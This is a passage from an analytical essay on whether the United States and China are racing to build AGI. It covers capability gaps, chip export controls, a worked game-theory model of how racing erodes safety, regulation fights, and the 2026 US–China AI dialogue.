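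Other measures show a much smaller gap. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, the state-run China Daily was reporting around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These percentages depend heavily on the test. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on cyber tasks in the governments' assessment, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. A lag of about six months is the safer summary, and it may be growing. Parekh's *AI* (2026) puts the American lead at nine months and describes how Washington and the American labs moved in November against smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and the copying of American models.

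### How the hawks reply

China's conduct is better evidence of its aims than its statements, because conduct is harder to fake. Hawks can argue that a government planning to race would not announce it. In 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition" over AI, but the Believer dismissed this as diplomacy, which it may well have been. In 2023, however, Baidu had to wait months for a licence before it could release its chatbot to the public, and a government in a hurry would be unlikely to require one. A secret project on the American scale would also need a vast data centre, which Epoch AI can measure from satellite images.

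Qian makes a subtler version of this reply, arguing that Chinese labs can do the relevant work openly without using the words American analysts look for. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed lab, published research in 2025 on a system that feeds records of its own work back into its training, and said it had discovered over 100 new neural network designs in two days. The institute presented this as a contribution to AI+. MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Neither mentioned recursive self-improvement. Qian doesn't think they were hiding anything, since automating programming is useful whatever one believes about AGI. But these examples weaken the sceptics' argument from AI+, because a policy that never mentions AGI can still fund research towards it.

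The most important dispute is over chips. The Believer said that Chinese companies would build giant clusters if American export controls let them get the chips. The Skeptic replied that China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but had scattered them across small, often idle sites because nobody believed in AGI enough to bring them together.

The 2026 evidence on companies' aims favours the Believer. Firms that rent chips abroad, and in some cases apparently smuggle them, clearly want more than they have. Epoch AI's researchers also attribute much of the hardware gap to the export controls. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia and probably won't catch up by 2030. The low Chinese spending figures are therefore much weaker evidence of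 what the companies want than sceptics have assumed.

After Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing restricted imports of it to protect China's own chip industry. This is probably the sceptics' best single piece of evidence that the government isn't racing to AGI, because the restrictions limited Chinese AI companies' access to chips they wanted. If China's leaders thought that AGI was two or three years away and would decide everything, they would have taken every chip on offer. Their choice makes sense only if they expect a longer contest or care more about self-reliance.

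Some hawks say that China's motives don't matter. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire puts China six to eight months behind and says that it is "exploiting every avenue available" to stay that close. For some purposes motives are irrelevant, because a model can be used for hacking whether or not its developer is racing anyone. Epoch AI found that Zhipu's GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, could break into recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

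But McGuire's own account of how China keeps up makes it look more like a follower than a racer. He says Chinese labs send American models hundreds of thousands or millions of queries and train their own models on the answers, a practice called distillation. The White House has accused Moonshot of doing this for Kimi K3, and of training it on banned American chips in Thailand. A lab that relies on distillation needs someone ahead of it to copy. Brookings thinks distillation explains only part of China's progress, since Chinese labs have also published innovations in efficiency. They therefore would not stop if the Americans did, though they would probably slow down.

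Aschenbrenner feared that Beijing would start pursuing AGI later and then move very fast. It could change its policy quickly and order companies to pool the chips they have, and it has plenty of electricity to run them. But if Epoch AI's forecasts to 2028 and 2030 are right, China could not quickly make the chips it lacks. Washington can also restrict the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A Chinese crash programme would therefore start at a severe disadvantage, unless AGI needs much less computing power than American labs think.

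Many Chinese scientists are pursuing such a route. Qian finds a common idea in their work: an AI should take in images and sound as well as text, use a "world model" to predict what will happen when it acts, and learn from the results through a robot body. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University thinks that AI must progress from talking to people, to acting in virtual worlds, to acting in the physical one. Local governments already pay for training camps where hundreds of robots practise everyday tasks. This approach may appeal partly because it draws on China's strength in manufacturing and makes the country's shortage of chips matter less.

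If these scientists are right, Americans who count chips and compare chatbots are watching the wrong things. The scientists' work shows that serious researchers in China want AGI, some of them with state backing. But it is poor evidence of a race, because learning from physical experience is slow and Qian expects this loop to take far longer to close than the one American labs have in mind. She also suspects that the state supports robotics mainly because China's workforce is shrinking.

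### Signs of a change

ChinaTalk's writer ended the 2025 debate by saying it would count as a change if the government or major investors radically centralised resources while changing their tone in public.

The official tone has changed, and the Five-Year Plan and the Qiushi essay both go further than anything the Believer could quote. Zhipu's share sale shows that investors have shifted somewhat too. The Skeptic had also said that nobody in China was building clusters of 100,000 chips, but Hart reports that DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 Huawei chips at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia. Each of those chips is much weaker than Nvidia's best, but putting that many in one place suggests that DeepSeek is aiming for more than chatbots in household appliances.

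China's government has a national target for computing power and plans a great deal of investment, but as of December 2026 there is no public sign that it is pooling the country's chips or its best researchers in a single AGI project. Several Chinese companies are trying to reach AGI about as fast as their chips allow. The government has become interested in AGI but is still putting most of its effort into using existing AI.

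## Whether race framing raises the danger and blocks cooperation

Whether or not China is racing, the sceptics think that racing makes AI more dangerous, and that talk of a race makes it harder for the US and Chinese governments to address the danger. The usual starting point for the first claim is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short game-theory paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

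### How a race wears away safety

In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e, which Armstrong and his co-authors call enmity, measures how much a team minds a rival winning. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

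Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing. The paper gives the answer without the steps, but they are short:

1. The leader chooses safety s. The runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, which cancels out the leader's advantage.
2. If the runner-up goes just below that level, its AI works with a probability of almost exactly s − Δ, so that is its expected payoff.
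3. If it gives up instead, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the runner-up then gets 1 − e. Its expected payoff is s(1 − e).
4. Cutting corners therefore pays only if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can take precautions up to Δ/e without tempting the runner-up to undercut it. It has no reason to take fewer, because its own expected payoff is s. Safety can't exceed 1, so the leader chooses s = min(1, Δ/e), and the probability of disaster is 1 − s. Here are the results for two sizes of lead:

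| Enmity (e) | Probability of disaster, Δ = 0.2 | Probability of disaster, Δ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

For example, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of s = 0.5. The runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.3, for an expected payoff of just under 0.3. If it gives up instead, it has an even chance of getting 0.6, for an expected payoff of 0.3.

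Both camps can use this model. The risk falls as hostility falls if the lead stays the same, which is the sceptics' point. It also falls as the lead grows if hostility doesn't change, which is what Aschenbrenner and Amodei say.

However, only a lead over its closest rival gives a developer room to slow down. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think the real race is between American firms. If OpenAI's closest rival is Anthropic or Google, setting China back another six months doesn't let OpenAI slow down. A lead over China improves safety only if the American firms first agree on limits among themselves, as Amodei proposed in September 2026.

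The model also implies that more information can make disaster more likely. For two teams with e = 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues put the probability of disaster at one-half if neither team knows any capability, including its own, and at two-thirds if all capabilities are public. Public test scores and satellite pictures of data centres may therefore make a race worse by showing each side how close the other is. But secrecy makes trust harder to build.

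The model gives every team the same enmity towards every other, and it excludes values of e above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. More importantly for this dispute, it fixes the lead and the enmity in advance, so nothing one team does can make its rival try harder or hate it more. The leader gives up nothing for its lead, and the teams can't bargain or share safety research. The model explains why a close and bitter race is dangerous, but it doesn't show whether an American push would produce a comfortable lead or a closer and more bitter race.

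### Can racing defeat itself?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to answer that question in *Against racing to AGI*. They begin with the payoffs as a supporter of racing might see them, then revise them twice. The numbers are the payoffs to one country, and only their ranking matters.

| | Supporter's view | After counting the risks | After doubting dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
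| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first column is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing no matter what the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had raced.

The first revision reflects the damage a race does to safety. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with AI systems at each level of capability before better ones replace them. Much safety research also consists of tests for when a developer should stop, which are of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping. Faster development also doesn't speed up legislation or treaty negotiations.

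The second revision reflects doubts about a decisive strategic advantage. A country may need to be many generations of AI ahead to dominate its rivals, and a rival that is falling behind can steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centre. A very fast takeoff might produce a big enough gap, but it would also make it more likely that nobody would control the winning system.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. In the last column, racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. On these numbers, a government that saw even a small chance of a Chinese race would still race. That changes if a race between both countries is worse than letting the rival race alone. They think it might be, since human extinction could be much worse than Chinese domination, but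 they leave the question open. Aschenbrenner's case depends on a race between both countries being better than letting China race alone.

The sceptics' main reply is that whether a country races depends partly on what its rival does. If the United States pushes ahead because it expects a race, it could cause one by persuading Beijing that it must race to avoid being dominated, or that mutual restraint is hopeless.

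The record so far gives only limited support to the claim that talk of a race will cause one. Two years of loud American talk of this kind had not set off a visible Chinese crash programme by December 2026, though it still could. Beijing's interest in AGI had grown, but the technology had also improved enormously, which would have attracted any government's attention. China's drive to make its own chips looks like a much clearer response to American pressure.

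Rendall and colleagues add, drawing on the history of arms races, that the United States could lose the race, set off a war, or lose control of the AI, a danger that past arms races lacked. A government that expected its rival to gain permanent superiority might attack first, and Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a likely place for a conflict to begin. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would risk nuclear war over what still looked like ordinary research, but think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very fast.

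### Would a lead buy safety?

Aschenbrenner replies that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader can use part of it for safety work at the critical moment. The model supports his argument. Rendall and colleagues answer that his plan requires China not to attack while it falls behind, and then either to accept American terms or to lose a conflict without doing more harm than the United States can bear. They add that the plan requires an American government that wants to use the lead for safety, and they see little sign of one.

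September 2026 was a fair test of that last point, because Amodei asked to use some of the lead and Trump refused. A hawk can say that another president might choose differently, or that it was too early to use the lead. But politicians who have presented the lead as the goal will find it hard to give any of it up.

The hawks also reply that China would not stop if the United States did. In 2023 testimony to Congress, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Amodei said that pausing American AI would only "hand over its power" to adversaries with different values. This is a strong argument against a one-sided pause, since Chinese companies would probably carry on, though more slowly.

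The argument is much weaker against a pause that both countries agree to. The question then is whether each could catch the other cheating and how it would respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want verification methods and heavy penalties such as sanctions, but admit there are few concrete proposals for enforcement.

They also consider a plan by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang called mutual assured AI malfunction. Each country would threaten to wreck any rival project heading for superintelligence, first by covert sabotage or cyberattack and, as a last resort, with missiles. Schmidt and Wang had both done a lot to spread the race framing, yet their plan is an alternative to racing. A serious weakness is that if data centres become hard to hack, only the missiles are left. Better algorithms may also eventually make giant data centres unnecessary, so the threat could delay superintelligence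 but probably not prevent it for good.

### Did China change the rules?

If race framing makes AI more dangerous in practice, one would expect it to have weakened regulation. American politicians and companies have used it for that purpose, but it is harder to show that it changed the result.

A good example is California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024. It would have required companies to take precautions against catastrophic harm from models that cost more than $100 million to train. Some opponents warned that the bill would help China, and OpenAI appealed to American competitiveness and national security in its letter against it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, saying that it singled out the largest models whether or not they were used in risky settings. His veto message did not mention China. The state's AI industry was also large and had plenty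 of influence of its own. A year later, when there was more talk of a race, Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

The framing was much more prominent in Washington. On returning to office in January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI and ordered an action plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The plan, published in July, had "Winning the Race" in its title. It directed federal agencies to consider the burden of a state's AI rules when deciding on funding, but also called for testing advanced models for national security risks.

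The race framing doesn't fully explain this change of policy, since Biden used it too. In his farewell address he said that America, not China, must lead the world in AI, but he also called for safeguards. Trump's administration was cutting regulation in many industries where there was no race with China. The framing gave it a good argument for a change it probably wanted to make anyway.

The prospect of losing to China did not persuade Congress to ban state regulation of AI, although almost everybody there accepted that there was a race. Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban, which supporters said America needed to avoid losing to China, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Trump later pursued the same aim by ordering the Justice Department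 to challenge state AI laws in court.

Competition may also have loosened AI regulation in China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes how the country's final 2023 rules on generative AI dropped a blanket licensing requirement from the draft, which fits the government's wish to help its companies compete. But the rules kept security assessments and strict controls on content, so competition did not override the party's other concerns.

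Race framing probably has its greatest effect on proposals to slow down. Following a rule about publishing safety plans takes a company very little time, and a politician can support the rule while still promising to beat China. But someone who wants a slowdown has to explain why China won't catch up, as Amodei found in September. Trump, however, didn't believe in the danger of an AI takeover, so he would very likely have refused a slowdown even without Chinese competition.

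### Two rivals who kept talking

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese protested against American restrictions, and the meeting produced no joint statement. No second round took place before Biden left office.

On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was sensible and required neither country to give up anything it wanted, but it included no means of verification. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a rule, since a country that was losing ground might be tempted to automate its launches. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. Three days after the Lima meeting, the USCC recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI.

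The next US–China agreement came amid the strongest race rhetoric yet. On 20 September 2026, a week after Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Chip controls were not on the agenda, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). By the end of Xi's state visit that week, the two governments had agreed to set up the alert channel and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI.

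The White House announced the talks as a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council announced them as an "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the White House's title doesn't mean that the two countries had agreed to discuss superintelligence in Aschenbrenner's sense.

The channel was even vaguer. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that nobody had said which incidents would justify using it. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

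Describing what he wanted from the dialogue, Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could help, because better tests make both countries safer without setting either back in the race. Rendall and colleagues cite a Cold War precedent in which the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks it used to prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

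Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third summit of the year. Xi called for closer coordination on AI security risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). A similar appeal had appeared in the Qiushi essay three days earlier. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The reported agreement covers far more than the Lima statement, which was only about nuclear weapons, but it is looser, because a human can be involved in a decision without controlling it.

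The same day, Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

This record refutes the claim that race talk makes cooperation impossible. Trump and Bessent negotiated with China while still saying that America had to win, and they got further than Biden's officials had in Geneva. Rivalry may even have helped, because a hotline is most useful between countries that take each other seriously as competitors.

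The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that race framing limits what the two countries are willing to agree on. At the September summit Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, which is unusually direct evidence. None of the commitments the two governments have announced would require either to delay a model, give up chips or let the other's inspectors into its laboratories. Mutual distrust is another possible reason, since it would make inspections difficult even without race framing. The talks have so far produced only agreements that slow neither country down, while the people most worried about a race want a slowdown.
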